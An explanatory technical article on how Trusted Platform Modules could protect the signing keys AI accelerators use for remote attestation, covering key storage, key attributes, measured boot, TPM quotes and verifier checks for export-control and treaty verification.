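# Using a Trusted Platform Module to protect the secret keys AI accelerators use for remote attestation

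## What an AI chip is asked to prove, and why it needs a secret key

An AI accelerator is a chip for training or running AI models, such as a data-centre GPU or one of Google's TPUs. It sits in a host, a server with its own processor, motherboard and operating system. Remote attestation lets such a device prove its identity and state to someone far away by sending a statement signed with a secret key inside the device. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small, standardised security processor that stores such keys, and many servers already contain one. Whether a TPM can protect the key that identifies an AI accelerator depends on what that key has to do and who wants to steal it.

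Suppose a verifier, the party that sends the questions and judges the answers, sends a message to a data centre in Gdansk. The owner has registered a particular chip there, accelerator A, and has promised to run only approved firmware (the low-level software that starts a chip and controls it) on it. The verifier wants evidence that accelerator A itself answered the message and that it had started approved firmware. But the verifier receives only a string of bytes over the internet. The owner controls the building, the network cable, the host and the chip, and could in principle have made up those bytes on a laptop.

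### Keys, signatures and certificates

Digital signatures can turn the bytes into evidence. A signature scheme starts with two linked numbers: a private key, which the device keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Call them *sk* and *pk*. There are two operations:

- Sign(*sk*, *m*) takes the private key and a message *m* and produces a signature *s*.
- Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) takes the public key, the message and the signature and returns yes or no.

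A signature made with *sk* passes the check with the matching *pk*. Without *sk*, nobody knows a feasible way to compute a passing signature for a new message, even after seeing many earlier signatures. Changing a single bit of *m* makes the old signature fail.

Firmware can be megabytes long, so devices usually report its hash instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same value. A verifier that has a list of approved firmware hashes can recognise the right version from its hash alone.

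The verifier also needs to know whose public key it has, because the owner in Gdansk could generate a new pair of keys and present the public half as accelerator A's. Certificates guard against this. A certificate is a signed statement in which one party, usually the manufacturer, vouches that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The verifier checks it with a manufacturer's public key that it obtained beforehand. In practice several certificates form a chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPUs, describes a chain of five. NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into each GPU. That key signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. The chain continues above the device's own certificate with one for the provisioner, one for the GPU model and finally NVIDIA's root certificate, which the verifier has to accept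 on trust.

Checks on the hardware also have to stop somewhere, and they stop at the root of trust, a component the verifier must assume works correctly because nothing beneath it checks it. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues use the term for components that generate no evidence about themselves, so somebody else has to vouch for them. In accelerator A, the root of trust would be a security block on the chip that holds the private key and hashes the first piece of firmware before it runs.

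### The exchange, step by step

With these parts the verifier can question accelerator A.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number that it will never use again, and sends it to the data centre as a challenge.
2. The host receives the nonce and passes it to accelerator A. The host is only a courier, and the verifier need not trust it.
3. The root of trust in accelerator A puts together a report containing the nonce and the hashes of the firmware that the chip has started.
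4. The root of trust signs the report with the private key, and the host sends the report, the signature and the certificates back.
5. The verifier checks the certificates up to the manufacturer's root and asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and looks up the firmware hashes in its approved list.

Engineers call this pattern challenge-response. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs follow it closely, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system for confidential AI computing. The main refinement is that a Hopper GPU generates its attestation key at boot from measurements of the boot hardware, then signs the public half with its permanent identity key. To check for revocation, the verifier queries an online service that NVIDIA runs.

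### Old answers and copied keys

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the owner could have accelerator A sign one honest report, save the report, load different firmware, and send the saved copy every time the verifier asked. The signature would pass because it is genuine. With a nonce in the challenge, the saved report contains the wrong number. Collecting reports for many different nonces in advance would not help, because with 256-bit nonces and a trillion saved reports, the chance that the next challenge matches one is about 10¹² / 2²⁵⁶, or roughly one in 10⁶⁵.

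Birkholz and colleagues point out that a matching nonce shows that the device signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but the values in the report may be much older. For example, a report signed this morning can contain a hash from a boot three months ago.

The bigger problem is that the signature check doesn't identify a chip. If Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) succeeds, it shows only that something holding *sk* signed the message. To conclude that accelerator A answered, the verifier must also assume that *sk* exists only inside accelerator A, which can't be established from the mathematics.

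Suppose the owner gets the key out of accelerator A (key extraction) and copies it to an ordinary server in Gdansk. The server receives a fresh nonce, writes a report that lists the approved firmware hash, which isn't secret, and signs it. The nonce matches. The certificate is genuine because the key it certifies hasn't changed. The firmware hash is on the list because whoever holds the key can put any hash in the report. Every check in step 5 succeeds, even though accelerator A may be across the border in Kaliningrad, running anything. One server could do this for a whole fleet, since a typical elliptic-curve private key is 32 to 48 bytes long and ten thousand of them fit into half a megabyte.

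This is why Birkholz and colleagues call the confidentiality of the signing key vital, and add that in many cases even the device's owner must be unable to extract it. Secrecy alone is not quite enough, because an owner who can't copy the key but can make the root of trust sign false reports can deceive the verifier just as well for as long as the chip stays connected.

### Three uses for the answer

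Companies that rent accelerators put their model weights and their users' prompts on somebody else's machines. Confidential computing is meant to let them do this without trusting the machines' operator. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that shields running code and data from that operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the customer's virtual machine runs in encrypted memory that the host's operating system can't read, and traffic between the processor and GPU, and between GPUs, is encrypted. The customer checks two signed statements, one about the virtual machine and one from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of attestation is verified. A cloud operator with a copy of the GPU's signing key could in principle imitate the GPU in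 software, pass the check, and read what the customer sent.

Governments want to use attestation for a different purpose, to find smuggled chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, written by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes that servers at known locations challenge a chip and time its replies. A fast reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The timing is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip, so the chip must also prove its identity. IAPS suggests using secret keys for this, possibly secured by a TPM.

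A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept location checks by "ping" through a trusted landmark server. It would also accept inspections of facilities or assurances from companies, neither of which needs a key in the chip. The bill is one of several on chip exports that lawmakers want in the annual defence act, and the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed them on 3 December 2026, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. There is disagreement about whether the pings would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that staff of Nvidia, a member of that association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according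 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though he has nothing in writing. It is also much easier to build a chip that can answer a ping than one whose owner can't fake the answer.

The most ambitious use is checking international agreements on AI development. States may hesitate to limit their own AI projects if they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) judges that rules about computation in data centres are not verifiable today but could be after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks, from whistleblower programmes to sensors on power lines, with security features inside the chips as the first layer. *Flexible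 Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) goes further by proposing a dedicated processor on the device to make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. In this setting the chip's owner may be a state. The manufacturer is also a concern, because a government that relies on a chain of certificates must trust the company at the top, which may answer to a rival government. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for the on-chip layer.

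### Who wants to cheat

These uses call for very different strengths of protection. Aarne, Fist and Withers, in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, distinguish three contexts by how hard the adversary will try. "Adversary" here means anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, and that can be an ordinary company avoiding a regulation. Brass and Aarne took over the scheme and attached protections and examples to it:

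| Class | What the adversary will do | Protection needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very averse to getting caught | Basic security | US technology companies under domestic rules |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends substantial sums but still wants to avoid getting caught | Exceptionally secure software or hardware | Shell companies and large international firms evading export controls |
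| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't mind discovery | Provably secure software or hardware | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies; hard cases of treaty verification |

The requirement in the last row is demanding. A mathematical proof can cover a protocol or a program, but it is hard to see how one could fully cover a chip in an attacker's laboratory. Ansari (2026) uses a newer division of adversaries into commercial, non-state and nation-state, and finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

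Copied keys cause the most trouble in the middle row. IAPS expects that even imperfect location checks would probably deter covert adversaries, because a firm that tampers with network delays will struggle to keep its false locations consistent and will eventually reveal the tampering. That seems right for delays but is much less convincing for keys, since a good copy gives correct answers every time and leaves nothing odd in the verifier's records. Further challenges are unlikely to expose a covert adversary who has extracted a key, but something else might, such as an inspector who opens the server. CNAS therefore recommends tamper-evident devices, on which an attack leaves a permanent mark, as a promising next step where occasional inspections are possible.

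Most everyday uses of a TPM are easier than this because the owner wants the protection to work. For example, an employer checks that its own laptops are healthy before they join the office network. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a timer inside a TPM that can force a machine to restart if malware has taken control of it. The attacker here is malware or perhaps a thief, and the owner helps the defence by locking the doors and installing updates. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but distrust the same device on somebody else's.

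In Gdansk, the suspect is the chip's owner, who has physical access to it. The owner can spend months on the attack, practise on other chips of the same model, and destroy a few. CNAS mentions that many multiplayer games now use a TPM to stop players from cheating on their own computers, but a chip smuggler has far more to gain than a cheating gamer and far more money to spend. The same report warns that companies don't typically design the commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Brass and Aarne raised the TPM only as a possibility. They concentrated on the timing and left the open questions about the key to future research.

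## How a TPM stores keys and limits their use

In its classic form, a TPM is a small chip on the motherboard with its own processor, memory and random number generator. The host can't read that memory and can only send the TPM commands. No command returns the private half of a key if the key's creator marked it as fixed to the chip. The host can ask the TPM to sign a message with such a key, but gets back only the signature. If accelerator A's identity depended on such a key, the owner in Gdansk could use the key as often as they liked but would have to break the chip's security to copy it to another server.

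TPMs follow a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium. Its *TPM 1.2 Main Specification* became an international standard in 2009 and supported only one public-key algorithm, RSA. The group published early revisions of TPM 2.0 in 2013, with a choice of algorithms and more flexible ways to authorise the use of a key. The current edition of its *TPM 2.0 Library*, Version 185 from March 2026, adds two algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, according to the group's announcement, *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026). A large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or elliptic-curve private key from the public key, so an attacker could copy the private key without touching the chip. SEALSQ's *QVault TPM 185 Technical Datasheet* (2026) already describes a TPM built to the new edition, but servers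 bought earlier have older TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's announcement mentions no change to how a TPM stores keys. The architecture volume of an earlier revision, the group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), describes key storage in detail.

### From a seed to a working key

A TPM has too little memory to hold every key its users might want. The designers' answer was to keep a few long random numbers in the chip, called primary seeds, and to derive or decrypt everything else on demand. Three seeds survive a restart:

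- The endorsement seed produces the endorsement key (EK), the long-lived key that identifies this one TPM and that its maker certifies.
- The storage seed produces the storage root key (SRK), under which the operating system and applications keep their own keys.
- The platform seed produces keys for the machine's built-in firmware.

Each seed must have at least twice as many bits as the security strength of the strongest algorithm on the chip, so a TPM that supports 256-bit AES encryption needs seeds of at least 512 bits.

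Suppose the host wants a new signing key.

1. The host sends a template, a list of properties such as the algorithm and the permitted uses, and asks for a primary key. The TPM computes it as *f*(seed, template), where *f* is a fixed one-way procedure. The same seed and template always give the same key, so the TPM can discard the key and recreate it later. The EK and SRK both come about in this way.
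2. The host asks for a signing key as a child of the SRK. This time the TPM draws the private key from its random number generator.
3. The TPM derives two further keys from a secret value *s* that belongs to the parent. One is *K*₁ = KDF(*s*, "STORAGE", *name*), where KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into others, and *name* is a hash of the child's public key and properties. The other is *K*₂ = KDF(*s*, "INTEGRITY"). The TPM encrypts the child's private key with *K*₁, then uses *K*₂ to compute a check value over the encrypted data and the name.
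4. The TPM gives the encrypted package to the host, which keeps it on an ordinary disk.
5. To use the key, the host sends the package back. The TPM recomputes the check value and refuses to go on if anybody has altered the package or the key's properties. Otherwise it decrypts the private key inside the chip and returns a handle, a temporary number that stands for the loaded key.
6. The host puts the handle in a signing command and receives the signature. After a restart it has to load the package again, unless someone with the right authority has told the TPM to keep the key permanently.

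Somebody who steals the disk therefore gets only encrypted data that no other TPM can open. A child key can also be the parent of further keys, so a single seed can support a tree of any size. But an attacker who reads the seeds out of the chip gets the whole tree, because they can recreate the primary keys and decrypt the packages beneath them in ordinary software.

The owner can also destroy keys. The TPM2_Clear command replaces the storage seed, which makes every key under the old seed useless. Replacing the endorsement seed is also possible but requires the platform firmware's authority, and the TPM's keys then no longer match the maker's certificates. After either action, the verifier would stop getting valid answers, but the owner still couldn't pass off a false key as the old one.

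A TPM's secret can be exposed before the chip leaves the factory. Generating RSA keys inside a TPM takes an unpredictable amount of time, which is awkward on a production line, so the Trusted Computing Group lets the TPM's maker inject an endorsement seed from outside and compute the matching keys on a faster machine. The maker then knows the seed, at least briefly, and the verifier has to trust that it kept no copy, since no later test of the chip would reveal one. This hardly matters for an employer checking laptops, but it could matter a lot between rival governments.

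### What a key's attributes tell the verifier about copies

Every TPM key has attributes, yes-or-no flags that its creator can set in any combination the TPM allows. The check value in step 3 covers these flags, so the owner can't change them on the disk after creating the key. Four of the flags matter for attestation.

| Attribute | Meaning when set | What a verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|
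| fixedParent | Nobody can move the key to a new parent on its own | Little by itself, since someone may be able to copy the parent and the key with it |
| fixedTPM | The key and all its ancestors are fixed in place | The TPM will not export the key |
| sensitiveDataOrigin | The TPM generated the secret part | The creator didn't supply the key, provided fixedTPM is also set |
| restricted | A signing key signs only hashes that the TPM computed | The owner can't have the TPM sign a forged TPM report |

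If the owner in Gdansk creates a signing key with fixedParent off, the owner can get an unencrypted copy of the private key. The TPM 2.0 command TPM2_Duplicate, which is meant for backing up keys or moving them to a new machine, encrypts the private key for a new parent. The owner can generate that parent in ordinary software, and so know its private half, then run the command and decrypt the result. The key's creator must write a policy that permits duplication, but the owner can do this when creating the key. Another attribute, encryptedDuplication, forces the TPM to encrypt exported keys, but the Trusted Computing Group concedes that whoever controls duplication can bypass this protection by using a software parent.

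A signing key with fixedParent set can still leave the TPM if the owner can duplicate its parent, because the copy includes the parent's secret value *s*, which can be used to decrypt every package below the parent. The fixedTPM flag prevents this. A TPM allows it on a key only when that key and every ancestor up to the seed have fixedParent set.

The sensitiveDataOrigin flag helps rule out a different trick, in which the owner generates a key on a laptop, keeps a copy and then puts the key into the TPM. The TPM checks this flag only when it creates a key, so an imported key can have the flag set or clear. But an imported key can't have fixedTPM set. A verifier that sees both flags set can conclude that the private key was created inside the TPM and that the TPM has not exported it. A primary key such as the EK counts as created inside the TPM even if the maker injected the seed from which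 the TPM derived it.

Restricted signing keys prevent the owner from forging TPM reports. With an ordinary signing key, the owner could write a false report and have the TPM sign it like any other document. Every report that the TPM composes begins with a fixed marker. When the TPM hashes data from outside, it checks the first few bytes and will not sign the hash with a restricted key if they match the marker. A verifier that finds the marker at the start of a message signed by a restricted key therefore knows that the TPM composed the message. Such a key is called an attestation key (AK).

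A verifier should require all four flags and evidence that a genuine TPM enforces them. That evidence starts with the manufacturer's certificate for the EK.

### A register that can't be wound back

Besides keys, a TPM holds platform configuration registers (PCRs), which accumulate hashes of the software a machine has started. PCs and servers usually have 24 of them. Software can't write a chosen value into a PCR. Apart from resetting it, the only possible change is the extend operation:

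new PCR = *H*(old PCR ‖ measurement)

Here *H* is a hash function, the measurement is normally the hash of a piece of software, and ‖ joins two strings end to end.

As a toy example, let *H* be the remainder when (10 × old + 7 × measurement) is divided by 97. The PCR starts at 0, the firmware's measurement is 12 and the operating system's is 30.

- After the firmware, the PCR is (0 + 84) mod 97 = 84.
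- After the operating system, it is (840 + 210) mod 97 = 80.

If the firmware were altered and its measurement were 13, the PCR would go to 91 and then to 53. If the right software loaded in the wrong order, the PCR would end at 50. The final value depends on every item and on their order. In this toy version, an attacker could easily find an extra measurement that changes 53 back to 80. With a real 256-bit hash, this would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, so malware that starts late can't remove the record of its own loading.

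When a server starts, its processor runs a first piece of code that measures the next piece before handing over control, and that piece measures the one after. If the first piece records false measurements, the later PCR values won't reflect what the server actually ran. Most of the important PCRs reset only when the machine restarts, though the rules for each type of machine let software reset certain others. An AK can sign PCR values together with a verifier's nonce to produce a quote.

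### Conditions on using a key

A key's creator can attach conditions to its use. The simplest is a password. TPM 2.0 also supports authorisation policies, which can combine several conditions, such as that certain PCRs hold specific values or that a specified outside party has signed an approval. The TPM represents a policy as a single hash, built up much like a PCR value. To use the key, the host goes through the conditions one by one, and the TPM extends a running hash for each one that holds. The TPM allows the operation only if the final hash equals the one stored with the key. For PCR conditions, the TPM also detects whether a register has changed between the check and the key's use.

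Sealing applies the same method to data. The host gives the TPM a secret, such as a disk encryption key, and the TPM encrypts it and releases it only when the stated policy is met. If someone starts the machine with altered firmware, the PCR values differ, so the disk stays locked.

Sealing accelerator A's identity key in the host's TPM and releasing it to the accelerator at each start would be a poor design, because unsealing returns the secret in the clear to the host. The owner can intercept it there, perhaps by attaching probes after approved software has started. A signing key with fixedTPM never leaves the TPM in the clear, so it is much safer to have the TPM do the signing.

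Requiring an outsider's approval could be more useful. For example, the TPM could require a regulator's signature before accelerator A's key can sign anything. If the approval includes a random number from the TPM's current session, it works only for that session on that TPM. Only the TPM enforces conditions on the key, so anyone who copies the key out of the chip can use it without meeting any of them.

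To stop people from guessing passwords, a TPM counts failed attempts and locks itself after too many. The Trusted Computing Group suggests a limit of about 10 for companies. On laptops, the TPM might then lower the count by one every few hours, which allows another guess. At one guess every two hours, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs would take more than two years. For servers, the suggested wait is 2³² − 1 seconds, about 136 years, so in practice an administrator has to unlock the TPM.

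Microsoft's *TPM fundamentals* explains that the lockout is global because counting failed attempts separately for each key isn't practical. A program that enters too many wrong passwords could therefore block other programs' keys, so an attestation key that must be available at any moment should have the attribute that exempts it from lockout. Lockout doesn't stop the owner in Gdansk from using the key, because the owner chose the password and doesn't have to guess it.

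A TPM can also hold monotonic counters, numbers that commands can raise but never lower. An attacker can't reset a counter by deleting it and creating a new one, because the new one doesn't start from a lower value. Counters can therefore be used to detect old copies of data. Suppose the host keeps a usage log for accelerator A and raises the counter with each entry. If the owner restores last month's disk, the log might end at entry 40 while the counter is at 55. A key's policy can also refer to a counter, making the key permanently unusable once the counter passes a certain value.

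### Four kinds of TPM

The specification mostly defines how a TPM responds to commands and leaves open how to build one. The Trusted Computing Group describes a separate chip on a slow connection as one reasonable design, and code running on the main processor in a protected mode as another. In practice there are four kinds of TPM, and the same flags on a key provide very different levels of protection depending on the kind.

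| Kind | Where the secret lies | Whom the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | In a separate security chip on the motherboard | The TPM's maker and whoever fitted it to the board |
| Integrated | In a dedicated security block inside a larger chip | The maker of the larger chip |
| Firmware | In a protected mode of a processor, often with encrypted data in a flash chip on the motherboard | The processor's maker and the authors of its protected firmware |
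| Virtual | In a program's memory and a file on the server | Whoever runs the server |

A discrete TPM keeps the seed in a chip designed to resist physical attack, but the wires between that chip and the processor are exposed. Integrated and firmware TPMs have no such wires on the board. However, a firmware TPM shares hardware with a large general-purpose processor, and a flaw anywhere in the protected mode can expose the seed.

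Virtual TPMs give each virtual machine in a cloud its own TPM, in software. This works if the customer trusts the cloud company. In Gdansk, a virtual TPM would offer almost no protection, because the owner runs the server and can copy the file that holds the TPM's entire state. The copied key would still have fixedTPM set, because the TPM never exported it. Running the virtual TPM inside a trusted execution environment is an improvement because it shifts trust to the processor's maker, but the virtual TPM is then only as secure as that environment.

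A verifier must therefore identify the type of TPM before it reads any attributes. Against an owner with a laboratory, only a discrete or integrated TPM built to resist physical attack seems worth considering.

### What a security certificate covers

Makers of discrete TPMs usually have outside laboratories examine them under two schemes, FIPS 140 and Common Criteria. One typical chip described in Infineon's *OPTIGA™ TPM SLB9672 TPM 2.0 FW15.xx Datasheet* (2024) has a FIPS 140-2 certificate at Level 2 and a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.4.

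FIPS 140 is the North American government standard for cryptographic equipment. Laboratories check that a module computes approved algorithms correctly, tests itself, separates the roles of its users and can erase its keys. The levels run from 1 to 4. At Level 2, the package must show signs of tampering but need not prevent it. FIPS 140-2 doesn't require general resistance to side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or emissions, that reveal a secret. Laboratories assess defences against them only if the maker claims to have any. FIPS 140-3 is replacing FIPS 140-2, and the US standards agency planned to move the remaining 140-2 certificates to its historical list in September 2026.

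Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory tests a product against a written set of security claims. For TPMs, the claims usually follow the Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2021), written for TPMs in PCs. "EAL4" describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the design and the maker's processes, though it is often mistaken for a grade of strength. AVA_VAN.4 is more informative here, because it means the evaluators looked for weaknesses and judged that the chip withstands attackers with "moderate" potential. That score combines time, expertise, inside knowledge, access to the chip and equipment. A higher grade covers attackers with high potential. A moderate rating is respectable for an office PC and might deter a smuggling firm with a limited budget, but it is no basis for confidence against a state intelligence agency, which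 is the adversary in the hardest treaty cases.

Both certificates apply to a particular chip with particular firmware, and researchers have broken certified TPMs with methods that the evaluators missed. The verifier must also determine whether the TPM is running the evaluated firmware or a later fix. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* introduces firmware-limited keys, which help with this. A TPM can use such a key only while running the firmware version the key is tied to, so a correct response made with a certified firmware-limited EK shows which version is running.

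No certificate for a TPM covers the server around it. The laboratory that evaluates the TPM doesn't check whether someone has moved the chip to another motherboard, whether the host's first piece of code takes accurate measurements, or what hardware is in the expansion slots.

### What the chip doesn't see

A TPM responds to commands but doesn't inspect the host's memory, monitor its network traffic or stop programs. The Trusted Computing Group describes the TPM's purpose as letting an independent party determine whether the rest of the system has been compromised. A small exception is the countdown timer that can force a restart, but it works only if the motherboard is built to act on the signal.

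TPMs are also slow. A discrete TPM commonly takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds to produce a signature. That is acceptable for an hourly identity check, but it is a problem for a location check that infers distance from response time, because light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. TPMs are also too slow to hash large amounts of data. If a host could feed data to a TPM at 4 megabytes per second, hashing 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory would take more than five hours. Other hardware therefore has to do the hashing, and the TPM signs the result.

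The most serious limit for AI accelerators is that a host TPM cannot observe the accelerator. Suppose the server in Gdansk reads accelerator A's firmware hash at each start and extends a PCR with it. The owner then ships accelerator A to Kaliningrad and changes the server's software so that it keeps sending the TPM the old hash. If no PCR recorded the software change, the PCR values are the same as before. The AK is still restricted, fixed to the TPM and uncopied, but the TPM uses it to sign a genuine report about an accelerator that is no longer in the server.

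## How a TPM reports what software a machine has started

A host TPM can provide evidence about the server around an accelerator, though it can't observe the accelerator itself. The server in Gdansk runs a series of programs, from built-in firmware to an operating system, before anyone can use its accelerators. Those programs load the accelerators' driver and carry their messages, so a verifier has good reason to check which ones started. Measured boot is the chain of measurements that records these programs in the PCRs.

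The TPM reports measurements but does not take them. *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, a University of Waterloo lecture (Caulfield, 2025), describes it as a root of trust for reporting, not for measurement. The verifier therefore has to trust both the TPM and the code that takes the first hash.

### Who supplies the evidence and who judges it

Birkholz and colleagues divide remote attestation into roles, and one organisation can hold several of them.

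| Role | Task | Example for the Gdansk server |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server, including its TPM |
| Endorser | Vouches for the parts that produce the evidence | The makers of the TPM and the server |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes that good evidence should contain | The makers of the firmware and operating system |
| Verifier | Judges the evidence | A checking service |
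| Verifier owner | Sets the rules for judging it | A regulator |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | An export-control office that decides where to send inspectors |

The relying party decides what to do based on an attestation result, such as "approved software, one update overdue", and may never see a hash.

### From the first instruction to the operating system

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) specifies how measured boot works on PCs, and many servers also follow it. A typical boot goes as follows.

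1. The processor and the TPM reset together, which returns the boot PCRs to their starting values. If the owner could reset the TPM alone, they could feed it the hashes of an approved start that never happened.
2. The processor begins with the static root of trust for measurement, a piece of code that only the manufacturer has the means to change. This code extends PCR 0 with its own version identifier. It then hashes the rest of the motherboard's firmware into PCR 0 before running it.
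3. The firmware records the machine's settings in PCR 1, including the order in which it tries boot devices. Updates to the processor's internal code, known as microcode, usually go there as well.
4. The firmware looks for add-in cards. Some carry a small driver for the main processor to run during start-up, for example so that the server can load its operating system over a network card. The firmware hashes each driver into PCR 2 before starting it and records the drivers' settings in PCR 3.
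5. The firmware records its Secure Boot policy in PCR 7. Secure Boot is a separate mechanism that refuses to start software without an approved signature. Measured boot blocks nothing and only keeps a record.
6. The firmware extends PCRs 0 to 7 with a separator, a fixed value that marks the end of its preparations. If it failed to take a measurement, it uses a different value, so the verifier can see that something went wrong.
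7. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, into PCR 4 and starts it. The layout of the disk goes into PCR 5.
8. The boot loader should hash the core of the operating system before starting it. PCRs 8 to 15 belong to the operating system, and the Trusted Computing Group leaves their use to its makers. On many Linux servers the boot loader GRUB puts its commands into PCR 8 and the files it reads into PCR 9.

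By default, the firmware leaves serial numbers out of the PCRs so a company can use the same expected values for a whole fleet. A thousand identical servers can have identical PCRs, and a verifier can distinguish them only by their attestation keys. For the same reason, replacing accelerator A with another of the same model may not change any PCR.

An owner may be able to turn off measurements in the firmware's settings. The firmware must then also disable the TPM, so that the verifier receives no quote rather than a misleading one.

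### The event log

A PCR's final value doesn't reveal which items went into it. Each time the firmware extends a PCR, it therefore adds an entry to an event log in the host's ordinary memory. An entry contains:

- the number of the PCR
- the type of event, such as "driver from an add-in card"
- the hash that went into the PCR, once for each hash algorithm in use
- the size of the descriptive data that follows
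- the data itself, which for a driver includes its path, meaning the slot or disk it came from.

The smallest entries are tiny. A separator with two hashes takes up 76 bytes.

The owner can edit the log, but a verifier can detect any change to the hashes by checking them against the PCRs. The description next to a hash is less reliable. A driver's hash covers the program but not its path, so the owner could change the path without affecting any PCR. A verifier should therefore identify a driver by its hash and treat the path only as a hint. Some entries are only informational and never enter a PCR, and the Trusted Computing Group describes their contents as "valuable but untrusted".

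The log also comes in two parts, because the operating system collects it before the firmware has finished, and the firmware copies any later entries into a second table. OpenBMC's *tpm event log* explains that Linux has to join the two without counting an entry twice. If Linux joined them incorrectly, the log would no longer match the PCRs, even on a server that hadn't been tampered with.

### What the TPM signs

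When the verifier's nonce arrives, the host sends the TPM a TPM2_Quote command with the nonce, a list of PCRs and the handle of the attestation key. The TPM composes a statement and signs it. The technical guide *TPM2 Quote* lists the statement's fields.

| Field | Content | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| magic | A fixed marker | Under a restricted key, shows that the TPM composed the statement |
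| type | The kind of statement | Stops another kind of TPM report from passing as a quote |
| signer | An identifier for the attestation key | Links the statement to one key |
| extraData | The nonce | Rules out an old quote |
| clockInfo | A clock, two counters and a flag | Shows whether the machine has restarted |
| firmwareVersion | The version of the TPM's own firmware | May reveal an outdated TPM |
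| pcrSelect | The PCRs covered | Shows what the host left out |
| pcrDigest | One hash over all the selected PCR values | Fixes those values |

The host chooses which PCRs a quote covers, so the verifier has to check the selection. If the owner replaced the boot loader and asked for a quote over PCR 0 alone, the signature would be valid and PCR 0 would hold the expected value. The selection also names a hash algorithm, because a TPM can keep a separate bank of PCRs for each one. The firmware must extend every active bank. Otherwise, software that starts later could fill an untouched bank with the hashes of an approved boot.

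According to *tpm2_readclock(1)*, a manual page from the Linux software tpm2-tools, the clock counts the milliseconds the TPM has had power since somebody last cleared it, so it doesn't give the time of day. The "safe" flag shows whether the TPM may already have reported a later clock value, as can happen after a power cut. The counters are more useful. The reset count rises at each full start, and the restart count covers events such as waking from sleep.

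Suppose the verifier challenges the server in Gdansk once a day and sees reset counts of 41, 41 and 44. The first two quotes describe the same start. The server then started three times before the third quote, and the PCRs in that quote describe only the last start. The owner could have run anything after the other two starts and returned to approved software before the third quote. Crashes and updates also cause restarts, so the jump is a reason to investigate but not proof of cheating.

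For privacy, the TPM disguises these counts if the attestation key is in the storage hierarchy, the tree of keys rooted in the storage seed. The TPM code in Android's *Attest spt* adds a secret number *c*, derived partly from the key's identity, to the reset count. The verifier sees 41 + *c* and 44 + *c* (the counter wraps round at 2³²) and can still subtract one from the other to get 3. The TPM disguises its firmware version in the same way, so the verifier can detect a change but can't tell which version is running. A verifier that needs the true values should ask for an attestation key in the endorsement hierarchy.

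The Trusted Computing Group says attestation keys in the newest TPMs can use the quantum-resistant algorithm ML-DSA. The shortest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, but the extra size hardly matters for an hourly report.

### The verifier's checks

The verifier receives the quote, the signature, the event log and usually a list of the PCR values. It can then run six checks.

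1. **Signature.** It checks the signature with the attestation key's public half and makes sure that the statement begins with the marker and has the type "quote".
2. **Enrolled key.** It looks the key up in its register. The key must belong to the server in question, and the verifier must already have evidence that a genuine TPM holds it.
3. **Nonce.** It compares the nonce with the one it sent.
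4. **Replay.** It makes sure that the quote covers all the PCRs it asked for. Starting from the reset values, it repeats every extend operation in the log, hashes the final values together and compares the result with pcrDigest.
5. **Reference values.** It compares each hash in the log with a list of approved ones. Where an entry records a setting, it first checks that the hash matches the data and then reads the setting.
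6. **Policy.** It decides what the findings mean. The rules might reject an unknown boot loader outright but allow fourteen days to replace an old network driver.

The first four checks show that the log is an accurate copy of what the TPM received. A server running malware can pass all four, because only the fifth check shows whether the software was trustworthy.

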